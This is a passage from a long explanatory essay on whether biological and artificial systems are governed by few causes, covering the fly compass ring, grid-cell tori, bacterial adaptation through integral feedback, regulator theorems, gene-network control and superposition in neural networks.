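The fly's wiring diagram does not look like a ring at first. In *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes*, Shan and Litwin-Kumar (2025) show a table of the connections between compass neurons and the neurons that shift the bump. The table has no visible pattern until they sort the neurons of each type by preferred direction, which reveals diagonal bands. Their program can also find this order from the connections and cell types alone. This is a good example of Wentworth's point that a system can look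 tangled because people have described it badly. The pattern is only approximate, so a search for exact symmetry would have missed it.

A small ring also has to be tuned precisely. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analysed rings with as few as six neurons. Suppose something nudges the bump slightly sideways. In their model, the ring feeds back g times the nudge, where

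g = (J/N) × Σ sin²θ

Here N is the number of neurons, J is the strength of the connections that depend on direction, and the sum covers the active neurons, each at an angle θ from the middle of the bump. If g is below 1, the bump slides back after a nudge. If g is 1, the bump stays where the nudge put it, so the ring can hold any direction. With six neurons, three of them active at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, the sum is 1.5, so g is 1 when J is 4. If J is 3, g is 0.75 and the ring can hold only six directions.

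In recordings from flies walking in darkness, the bump often stayed in place for seconds and showed no sign of favouring any direction. If the model is right, flies have some way to keep their connections close to a suitable value, and that mechanism is another cause of the compass's accuracy. Kim and colleagues also saw the bump's height change for reasons they could not fully explain, so the short list of causes explains its position better than its height.

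Several insect species seem to share this design. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports that the matching neurons have a nearly identical overall shape in all six species examined.

### A doughnut in the rat

Rats have a similar system for location. A grid cell fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Cells with the same spacing belong to one group. If the rat walks one spacing along the pattern, the activity of the whole group returns to what it was. The group therefore represents one small tile of floor over and over. Joining two opposite edges of the tile makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

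In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for a torus in the activity of six groups of grid cells from three rats. In one group they recorded 149 cells at once, so each moment's activity was a point in a space of 149 dimensions. After simplifying the data, they placed a ball around each point and let the balls grow until they merged. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed hollow. As the balls grew, all of these features lasted much longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. Two angles specify a position on a torus, so two numbers captured much of the 149 cells' joint activity.

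The doughnut shape, or torus, appeared in all six groups of cells while the rats were awake, in five during dreaming (REM) sleep and in four during deep sleep. It probably comes from the connections between the cells, because a sleeping rat is not exploring a floor and a floor is not shaped like a doughnut. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the torus even in mice that were held by the head and could only run on a wheel.

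This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the fly, because Gardner and colleagues recorded the cells but did not push the activity to a new place on the torus to see if it stayed there. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear, so connections may not be the whole explanation.

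### A mouse turning a wheel

The best evidence that brains are tangled comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trained 139 mice on the same task in 12 laboratories. In each trial the mouse saw a striped patch on one side of a screen and used a small wheel to bring the patch to the middle. A correct choice earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The mice chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

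*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 699 insertions of thin probes into 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units. Many of these mixed the signals of several neurons, but 75,708 were clearly single neurons. The main analyses covered 201 regions.

| Signal | How widely it appeared |
|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 0.5 per cent of neurons, mostly in visual areas at first |
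| Coming choice | 4 per cent of neurons, across cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 regions |
| Reward or noise | Nearly every region |

The figures for the patch and the choice come from a strict test that compared only trials that were alike in every other respect. The signal about the patch reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and the main visual cortex after about 42. It appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 milliseconds or more. This looks like a fairly orderly path. The signals about reward look much less orderly, but some of them probably reflect licking, because they rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the tongue.

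Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour, but they also say that the data can't show whether the different systems make specific contributions. The second statement seems right to me only in the sense that recordings alone can't distinguish activity that causes a behaviour from copies of that activity, and it weakens the first. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, have since read the details of licking movements from more than 20 regions of the mouse brain. This again shows how far the signals spread, but not which of them matter.

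### Reading a signal and causing an act

Suppose one region starts each movement and sends a copy of its command to 99 others. An analyst could identify the movement from activity in any of the 100 regions, but silencing one of the 99 would not stop it. Brains do send such copies, partly so that an animal can tell its own movements from changes in the world.

In 2021 Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in mice that also reported what they saw by turning a wheel. Activity related to movement appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex. But when the researchers used a laser to silence one small patch of that surface at a time, the choices changed only if the patch was in visual cortex or in a frontal area called secondary motor cortex. At least in the cortex, the areas that affected choices were much smaller than the area that showed movement-related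 activity. The experiment did not test the midbrain and hindbrain, where Meshulam and colleagues found some of the strongest signals about choice.

Even the brain region with the clearest signal can be unnecessary for the task. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues studied monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in a parietal area called LIP predicted the monkeys' choices well, but silencing LIP with a drug had no measurable effect on their accuracy. Silencing MT, an area that responds to visual motion, made them much less accurate.

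Silencing can also mislead, as researchers found when they tried a version of it on a microprocessor. If two regions can each do a job, silencing either one changes nothing, just as knocking out one gene has no effect when another gene can do its work. Rayshubskiy and colleagues ran into this problem with DNa02, a neuron with one copy on each side of the fly's brain that carries steering commands towards the legs. The difference in firing between the left and right copies predicts how fast the fly turns, and the relationship is nearly linear. Activating one copy produced a small turn towards its side, but silencing both didn't change how fast the fly turned.

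The likely explanation is that DNa02 is one of many steering neurons, and that a fly can turn its body with several different leg movements. A later study destroyed both copies and found that flies turned more slowly when correcting their heading. So DNa02 is a cause of turning, though a fly can turn without it. The fly's brain therefore has a compact compass, but the steering that uses it is spread across many neurons.

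### Thousands of dimensions

Another argument for a tangle is that the activity of a brain region contains many separate patterns. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while showing the mice 2,800 natural images. They ranked the patterns by the share of the variance in the responses that each explained. As *The fractal brain* recounts, this share fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the tenth pattern explained about a tenth as much as the first and the hundredth about a hundredth.

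This decline is slow. If it holds exactly across 2,800 dimensions, the first ten explain 34 per cent of the variance, the first hundred explain 61 per cent, and about 1,200 are needed to explain 90 per cent. In a sloppy model where each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the first two account for 99 per cent of the total. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar power law in monkeys, though with only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that researchers studying people also need to look past the leading dimensions.

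Stringer and colleagues also showed why the variance might not fall off more slowly than this. If it fell off much more slowly, tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in the response. The mouse's visual cortex seems to keep about as much detail as it can without becoming so sensitive to tiny changes.

Activity can have many dimensions even when each part of it has few causes. A camera's sensor has millions of dimensions, one for each pixel, but each pixel's reading depends on little more than the light that falls on it and a few settings. Visual cortex has to represent forests and faces, so its activity would need many dimensions even if each neuron followed a simple rule. Likewise, the compass has few dimensions partly because a heading is a single angle. Stringer's result rules out a short summary of everything the visual cortex represents, but it leaves open how many factors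 determine any one part of it.

### The entangled brain

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, argues more broadly in his 2022 book *The Entangled Brain* that brain regions have so many connections, and take part in so many shifting networks, that few have a job of their own. The amygdala, for example, is often called the brain's fear centre, but it matters for only some kinds of fear, and it also takes part in attention and in learning about rewards. A patient known as S.M., who lost the amygdala on both sides to a rare disease, showed almost no fear of snakes or horror films, yet in 2013 researchers reported that breathing air rich in carbon dioxide gave S.M. a panic attack.

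Pessoa also thinks that ordinary ideas of cause and effect apply poorly to the brain, because its parts constantly influence one another. The fly's compass is a counterexample to the strongest form of this claim. Its neurons are entangled, and no single neuron is the compass, but one angle describes what they do together, and experimenters can set that angle. A circuit's behavior can therefore have only a few causes even when its neurons influence one another. Mutual influence between circuits is a bigger problem, and most of Pessoa's examples are of that kind.

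### How much detail matters

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give a reason to expect more successes like the compass. Models of the heading ring, the cerebellum and dopamine neurons' responses to rewards predict what single neurons do while leaving out nearly everything biologists know about neurons, including the exact timing of impulses and the channels that produce them. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that most biological details help a brain carry out its method without determining which method it uses, much as the chemistry of a silicon chip does not determine which program runs on it.

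They think a few details do matter. For example, a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent x and y, which vary independently between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one of them, it needs a baseline rate of 1 to keep its rate from going negative. If the neurons represent the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, each needs a baseline of 1.41 and fires 41 per cent more on average, so saving energy favours separate jobs. But if the sizes of x and y always add up to 1 or less, so that both are never large at once, the mixtures need a baseline of only 0.71 and mixing uses less energy. Whether neurons have separate jobs can therefore depend on what the animal encounters as well as on its brain.

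Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Leaving out whole kinds of detail also doesn't guarantee a short list of causes, since a model with no ion channels can still have millions of connections. Their best examples come from tasks that scientists could describe in advance. Theorists could predict a ring for headings and a torus for locations before anyone had recorded enough cells to see either shape, but nobody can yet write down what the visual cortex should compute when a mouse looks at a forest. Chirimuuta warns that laboratory conditions may also make brains look simpler than they are, and most of the flies in these experiments were fixed in place with little to look at.

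## Whether a system that must control itself has to be simple

The part of a fly's brain that steers it towards a goal uses two quantities, the fly's heading and the goal. The commenter who asked about pressure expects similarly short lists of quantities throughout living things, because an organism has to control itself.

A human body has about 40 trillion cells, which act together when a person picks up a cup. Suppose this required a thousand conditions, and the body got each one right 99 per cent of the time. All thousand would hold together about once in 23,000 attempts. With only three conditions, the person would succeed 97 per cent of the time. Each extra condition also takes effort to arrange. Since people pick up cups reliably, the commenter concludes that the brain must have levers with few causes. A virus similarly triggers one event that sets off a dependable cascade, rather than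 managing every step.

The commenter's argument depends on how flexible people are. They can pick up a cup they have never seen, with a sore wrist, while talking. One reply is that evolution or practice could have arranged the thousand conditions in advance. A player piano works this way, with no simple lever producing the music. Its paper roll has a hole for each of a piece's thousands of notes, but the roll plays only that piece.

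A lever is also only one of many causes of what it controls. A switch controls a lamp, but the lamp also depends on the bulb, the wiring and a distant power station. Moving a hand depends on oxygen, blood sugar and intact nerves. The argument therefore supports a short list of levers that work in normal conditions, but doesn't show that nothing else matters.

It also doesn't show that people will understand the system. Another reader took the principle to mean that whatever is controllable is understandable, and the commenter answered that "controllability implies simpleness" was closer to what they meant. People can control something without understanding it. For example, they took aspirin to relieve pain for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it does so.

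Ross (2026), a philosopher of science, argues in *Causal Explanation in Biology* that biologists explain an outcome by choosing the causes that give the most useful control over it. They explain a fruit fly's red eyes by its genes and the chemistry that follows from them, and leave out oxygen, although a fly without oxygen would have no eyes. If Ross is right, some biological explanations list few causes because biologists have left out those that are of little use for control.

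### A heater that adds up its errors

The commenter's argument is informal, but engineers have a precise example of how control can shorten a list of causes. In integral feedback, a controller measures a variable y, compares it with a set point y₀, and changes its own output x at a rate proportional to the error:

dx/dt = k(y₀ − y)

If the system settles, x has stopped changing, so y must equal y₀. The result doesn't depend on k or on anything else that affects y.

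The equation y = T + Gx can describe a heated room, where y is the indoor temperature, T the outdoor temperature, x the heater's power and G the warming per unit of power. The set point is 20 degrees. If it is 10 degrees outdoors and G is 2, the heater settles at 5 units. When the outdoor temperature drops to 4 degrees, the room falls to 14, and the heater's power climbs until it reaches 8 units and the room is back at 20. If opening a window then halves G, the power climbs to 16 units and the room returns to 20.

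A simpler controller might set the power in proportion to the present error, say x = 2(20 − y). It would hold the room at 18 degrees in the milder weather, 16.8 in the colder weather and 14.7 with the window open. The room's temperature would then depend on the weather, the window and the strength of the controller, whereas with integral feedback it depends only on the set point and the accuracy of the thermometer.

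Other properties of the room still have more causes. With k at 0.05 per minute, an error halves about every 7 minutes when the window is shut and every 14 minutes when it is open. The control also has a limited range. If the heater can supply only 10 units, the room with the open window reaches 14 degrees on the cold day, and from then on its temperature changes with the weather.

### Bacteria that adapt

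The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with the recent past and tumbles less while it is rising. To notice small changes at any concentration, it has to return to its usual rate of tumbling when the concentration stops changing. According to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course on biological circuits, it does this across concentrations that vary by a factor of more than 100,000.

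Earlier models achieved this only if the cell's chemistry had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a circuit that doesn't need such precision. Active receptors make the bacterium tumble, and attractants make receptors less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another, CheB, removes the tags. CheR works at a constant rate because it always has plenty of receptors to work on, and CheB acts only on active receptors. If A is the number of active receptors and M the number of tagged ones, then

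dM/dt = V_R − V_B × A/(K + A)

where V_R and V_B are the top speeds of the two enzymes and K is the value of A at which CheB works at half speed. The tagging stops changing when

A = K × V_R ÷ (V_B − V_R)

This formula does not include the concentration of attractant. For example, if V_R is 1, V_B is 3 and K is 10, A settles at 5. If a burst of attractant halves A to 2.5, CheB slows from 1 to 0.6 while CheR stays at 1, so tags accumulate until A returns to 5.

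This feedback fully cancels a change only if the change stops. In the heated room, if the temperature outdoors kept falling by 0.1 degrees a minute, the room would stay 1 degree too cool. Similarly, a bacterium tumbles less than usual for as long as it swims into more food.

Barkai and Leibler tested a more detailed version of the model by randomly changing all its chemical parameters at once, in more than 6,000 combinations. When every parameter was off by a factor of two, over 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. The altered models varied widely in how long they took to adapt.

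Two years later, Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this in living bacteria by altering the amounts of the proteins involved. The course chapter gives their measurements for CheR, including these:

| CheR (normal = 1) | Minutes to adapt | Tumbles per second | Precision (exact = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

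With attractant, the bacteria's tumbling rate settled within about 20 per cent of its settled rate without attractant, even though the time to adapt changed 22-fold and the usual tumbling rate more than tripled. Bacteria with no CheR did not tumble. The model also explained an older observation that tumbling rate and adaptation time differ among genetically identical bacteria and vary together. A cell contains so few CheR molecules that chance differences in their number would affect both.

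In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues showed that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral feedback, with the tags on the receptors adding up the error. They also argued that adaptation this reliable needs some form of integral feedback. In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle describe it as a known result that a large class of systems can adapt perfectly despite changes in their parameters if and only if they have integral feedback.

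This supports the commenter better than any single example, because it lets a biologist infer structure from behaviour. If a cell in that class holds a variable exactly, whatever happens to its parameters, some quantity in the cell must be adding up the error. That quantity need not be one molecule; in *E. coli* it is spread over thousands of receptors.

Real cells also rarely hold anything exactly constant. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. Cells fall short partly because growth dilutes the molecules that store the error. If the heater's controller lost 0.5 per cent of its output every minute in this way, the room would settle at 19.5 degrees in the milder weather and 19.2 in the colder. The weather would again affect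 the room's temperature, but a drop of 6 degrees outdoors would cool the room by only 0.3 degrees.

### Why control hides causes

Good control makes causes harder to find. Someone who recorded the heated room all winter would see the indoor temperature stay near 20 degrees, with small random wobbles. The temperature would not correlate with the weather or with the heater's power, so the heater would seem to do nothing. The weather and the heater's power would correlate almost perfectly, although the weather affects the heater only through the room's temperature.

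Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that control systems in general behave like this. Many statistical methods for finding causes assume that causally connected variables are correlated, an assumption called faithfulness. Kennaway argues that methods that need this assumption cannot be applied to control systems, because holding a variable constant against disturbances violates it. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, found that perfect adaptation can also mislead automated methods about the direction of causation. They tested their account on a model of a signalling pathway and on measurements of real proteins.

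Intervening on the controller reveals the hidden causes. If someone fixes the heater at 5 units, the room's temperature rises and falls with the temperature outside, degree for degree. If someone intervenes on anything else, the controller will compensate, and the intervention may reveal nothing. When biologists turned down genes in leukaemia cells, some of the genes seemed to affect no others. Some of those may have had effects that the cells had already corrected.

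### What the control machinery adds

The equipment that keeps one variable simple makes the rest of the system more complicated. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, compare a cell to a Boeing 777, which has about 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. Most of these keep the aircraft flying safely as conditions vary. If engineers removed nearly all of them, the aircraft would have about the same lift, mass and cruising speed in a wind tunnel. Likewise, of the roughly 4,000 genes in *E. coli*, biologists have classed fewer than 300 as essential in the laboratory. Csete and Doyle think the rest probably serve mainly to make the cell robust.

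They also argue that each new control system creates weaknesses that require another. The body keeps its oxygen and other internal conditions steady, which makes it a good place for parasites to live. It therefore needs an immune system, which can attack the body by mistake. Doctors treat some of the resulting damage with liver transplants and then suppress the immune system to protect the new liver, which lets infections and tumours grow.

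When a control system fails, the effects it was cancelling return. Blood sugar in a healthy person stays within a narrow range whatever they eat. In someone with type 1 diabetes, who has lost the cells that make insulin, blood sugar depends on the size of the meal, the dose of insulin, exercise, illness and stress. All of these could affect blood sugar before the disease too.

We should therefore expect an organism that must control itself to have complicated machinery that makes the variables it holds steady behave simply. Two biologists could disagree about whether the same cell is simple if one studied those variables and the other studied the machinery.

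### How much variety a regulator needs

One theorem even sets a minimum on how complicated a regulator can be. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of the study of control in animals and machines, published his law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Suppose an organism faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then

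number of different outcomes ≥ D/R

Suppose that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, even the best regulator then leaves 8 different outcomes, and it needs 64 responses to produce the same outcome every time. The immune system fits this well, since it faces an enormous variety of invaders and makes an enormous variety of antibodies. But the assumption doesn't always hold. A snail's shell gives much the same outcome for many different blows, without any regulator.

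The law requires a regulator to have enough settings, however few separate causes produce them. One dial with 64 positions has as much variety as six on-off switches. The heated room needs many levels of power but only one heater, because cold weather and an open window both act on one variable, temperature. An organism that must deal with cold, thirst and infection needs separate controls, because warming up does not relieve thirst. So the law rules out a simple regulator only where the disturbances that matter are of many different kinds.

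Roger Conant and Ashby made a bolder claim in 1970, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is narrower. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, the simplest regulators among those that keep the outcome as predictable as possible must be homomorphic images of the system. A homomorphic image is a coarse copy, in which several states of the system can share one state of the regulator.

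Suppose a room can be cold, comfortable or hot, and a building manager can warm it equally well with gas or electricity. A manager who tosses a coin between gas and electricity keeps the room just as comfortable as one who always uses gas. Only the second manager counts as simplest, because that manager's response depends only on the state of the room. In the theorem's sense, the rule "if cold, use gas; if hot, open the window; otherwise do nothing" is a model of the room. A rule that always did the same thing would also count as a model if that were best in every state.

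The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports that critics have found the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose and doubt that the proof establishes the headline claim. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) interprets that claim as requiring only a good approximation that captures the system's key functions without copying it.

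*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. Whenever such an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. The observer can treat those beliefs as being about the true environment, but something simpler may work as well. Because the theorem is about how an observer can interpret the agent, it doesn't establish that the agent contains a model someone could read by looking inside.

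### Four proteins or most of the genome

In 2011 two groups reached very different conclusions about how many parts of a cell one must control to direct the whole. Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási calculated that moving a network of genes from any state to any other requires controlling about 80 per cent of the genes separately.

In their method, each gene can control at most one of the genes it regulates, and somebody has to directly control every gene that no other gene controls. If six genes form a chain, each regulating the next, controlling the first is enough. If one gene regulates the other five, somebody has to directly control five of the six, because turning up the regulator turns up all its targets together. Gene networks have many genes that each regulate several others.

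Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert replied the same year that a few inputs are enough to reprogram a cell. Biologists had shown in 1987 that a single gene, MyoD, could turn connective tissue cells into muscle cells. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka started with 24 candidate genes and found four that together turned mouse skin cells into stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue.

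The two sides meant different things by control. Liu and colleagues asked what it would take to reach every possible state. If each of 20,000 genes could only be on or off, there would be about 10^6,020 states, and almost none of them would ever have occurred in a cell. Müller and Schuppert were interested in the states that cells actually settle into. Nine on-off switches have 512 settings, enough to give each of the body's few hundred cell types its own. A cell also moves by itself towards one of these stable states once something pushes it close enough, as a ball pushed over a ridge rolls into the next valley. Holding a cell outside the stable states would take constant effort.

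The figure of 80 per cent also depends on ignoring how each gene product decays. In 2012 Noah Cowan and colleagues showed that if every node in a network has its own rate of decay, one well-timed signal can in principle control the whole network. Suppose a regulator switches on two genes whose products have half-lives of 10 minutes and 60 minutes. An hour after the signal stops, less than 2 per cent of the first product remains but half of the second, so timing the signal can control their levels separately even though the genes share a regulator. Controlling thousands of genes this way would need unrealistic precision.

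Reprogramming is good evidence for the commenter's kind of lever. The four genes can start the change, but other conditions in the cell help determine whether it finishes. In the early experiments, far fewer than 1% of the treated cells became stem cells. In 2009 several groups found that more cells did if they lacked p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing.

### Obesity and cancer

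The reader who first connected control with understanding also raised the problem that an organism may have simple levers for things people don't want to control, and none for things they do. Human bodies probably regulated their weight well enough in the surroundings where people evolved, but those surroundings have changed, and the regulation may no longer work. A tumour makes itself grow, but that doesn't give doctors a lever for stopping it. The reader thought the same mismatch applied to AI alignment.

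The commenter replied that obesity probably does have a lever, and gave the example of semaglutide, a drug that imitates the appetite-reducing gut hormone GLP-1. In a trial published in 2021, people who took it for 68 weeks lost 15 per cent of their weight on average, compared with 2 per cent for people on a placebo. The commenter suspects that hormones work much as viruses do, by setting off cascades that the body already has.

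Semaglutide shows that a single drug can have a large effect on body weight, even in surroundings that people did not evolve in. Other results from the same trial suggest that the drug acts on only one cause among several. About one person in seven on the drug lost less than 5 per cent of their weight, while about a third lost 20 per cent or more. In a follow-up, people who stopped taking it regained two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. The drug seems to counteract the body's regulation of weight without permanently changing the weight that the body tends to return to.

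Cancers vary in how simple their causes are. Chronic myeloid leukaemia usually depends on one abnormal protein, which cells make after two of their chromosomes swap pieces. Patients who take a drug that blocks this protein can often expect a nearly normal lifespan. Most advanced tumours either have no single weak point or evolve resistance when a drug targets it. Natural selection gave the body ways to prevent many cancers, but there was no selection pressure to make an established tumour easy to switch off.

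### Control with nobody at the top

The commenter imagines a brain that has to steer the whole body, which would be very hard without simple levers. The philosophers of biology Bechtel and Bich argue in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms* (2024) that nothing in the body has that job, because a controller at the top would need all the information relevant to every decision. They think organisms rely instead on many local controllers that share information. They call this arrangement heterarchy, and in it A can control B, B can control C, and C can control A.

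When blood sugar rises too high, cells in the pancreas release insulin, and the liver takes up sugar in response and stores it. When blood sugar falls too low, other cells in the pancreas release glucagon, which makes the liver release sugar. Neither response needs the brain. But the liver's store eventually runs out, and then the animal has to eat. Neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, help start feeding. They respond to the hormones ghrelin, which signals an empty stomach, and leptin, which signals stored fat.

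Controllers deeper in the hypothalamus are harder to separate. Biologists named orexin neurons after the Greek word for appetite because they first found that these neurons promote eating. They later found that the neurons also help wake animals, and that silencing them was enough to put mice into deep sleep. Orexin neurons receive signals from many other controllers and send signals to many more. When the demands on an animal conflict, a group of structures called the basal ganglia lets one action proceed and suppresses the others, but Bechtel and Bich regard even the basal ganglia as just another part of the network.

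Local control removes part of the commenter's reason for expecting simple levers over the whole body, because no single controller has to get a thousand conditions right if each of a thousand controllers regulates one. It also gives a new reason to expect short lists of causes locally, since a controller in the pancreas only has to respond to blood sugar and a few other signals. But the lists still overlap. Poor sleep, for instance, makes the body respond less to insulin, so a complete account of blood sugar has to include causes far from the pancreas.

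### What a small genome allows

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on brain algorithms and AI safety, gives a different argument for a limit on the number of controls. Humans have roughly 20,000 to 25,000 genes, which have to build hair follicles and livers as well as brains. Evolution can adjust several things about each gene, such as which molecules can reach a particular site on its protein. Byrnes guesses that the genome has room to specify a few thousand types of neuron, each with its own evolved job.

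One such job is to save energy during starvation. When an animal is malnourished, one group of neurons makes another reduce the production of body heat. The chemistry of proteins doesn't make this connection any more likely than a useless one between hunger and goose bumps, so some part of the genome has to specify it. The genome can hold only a limited number of such instructions.

Byrnes also argues that a mutation that usefully makes one type of neuron more active might disturb two other types, and evolution would then need further mutations to repair the damage. These repairs can work only if there are at least as many things to adjust as requirements to meet. With two adjustable numbers a and b, evolution can make both equal 1, but it can't also make their sum equal 3.

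The limit applies only to what evolution designed, not to what a brain later learns. Byrnes compares the genome to a short training program, which can produce a neural network far larger than itself. Even for the designed part, a few thousand jobs is far more than the three causes of pressure, and the argument limits the number of jobs but not the number of genes that contribute to each.

halvorz, a commenter with a background in virology, doubted that the argument applies to biology. In halvorz's experience, one protein typically does many different jobs, and a gene's effect often depends on which other genes are present. halvorz regards this as a problem mainly when evolution has to produce a new function, because an organism can work perfectly well with all its side effects in place. Viruses are an extreme case, and they suggest that a small genome can make a tangle worse. HIV has only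 nine genes, and several of its proteins do more than one job.

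## Whether trained neural networks contain few-factor structure

Neurons in an artificial network, like the proteins of HIV, often do more than one job, and the jobs may be unrelated. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that some neurons respond to only one thing, such as a curve, but that this seems rare in large language models.

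Their explanation, superposition, is that neurons are the wrong units of description. A layer with d neurons turns each input into d numbers, called activations, which specify a point in a d-dimensional space. A feature can be any direction in that space. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another, but a layer can represent more than d features if their directions are only nearly at right angles. Each neuron then contributes to many features.

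### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the example of storing three colours in two numbers. The colours' directions are 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a mixture by adding the directions of the colours present. To read a colour back, the network multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that colour's direction and adds the products. It then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

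| Colours present | Stored numbers | Red, green, blue before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads a single colour perfectly. When two are present, it finds the right colours at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the result is the same as for no colour.

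The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each colour is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, all three coincide once in 8,000 inputs, compared with once in eight if each is present half the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

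Larger layers have room for many more features. Any two of 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 3 per cent. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps mostly cancel and disturb the reading of a feature by about 0.3, where 1 is full strength. But someone who picks 100 features that all push the reading the same way can shift it by 3 or more. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a gap of this kind. Leaving out constant factors, they show that a layer of 1,000 neurons can correctly identify nearly all random combinations of about 110 active features out of 10,000, but their guarantee for every possible combination covers only about 32. Superposition would therefore give a network clean features that work on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs chosen to disrupt them.

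Superposition certainly occurs in small networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that it was still a hypothesis for large language models in November 2026.

### Separating the features

If superposition is right, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Training adjusts the list to minimise

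(size of the reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the active features)

where λ sets how strongly the second term counts. In the colour example, the point (1, 0) could be one unit of red, or 4/3 of red plus 1/3 each of green and blue. Both reconstruct the point exactly, but their strengths add up to 1 and 2, so the autoencoder learns to use red alone.

A feature found in this way may not be the only cause of a behaviour. Researchers may be able to steer the behaviour by pushing the activations along one direction, even though other directions affect it just as much. And even if one direction were the only cause of one behaviour, the rest of the network might not break down into parts like it.

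### A network that adds with angles

The example that comes closest to being clean in all these ways also involves clock arithmetic, the task of the small network that behaves almost like a gas. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers on a 113-hour clock. Internally, it places the numbers around a circle.

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

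cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

The matching rule for the sine gives 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is correct.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998 out of 1. The network avoids this by arranging the numbers around five circles, with a different step size on each. On a circle where each step jumps 41 places, for example, the same wrong answer scores −0.65. Removing these five circles ruined the network's answers, while removing everything else did little harm.

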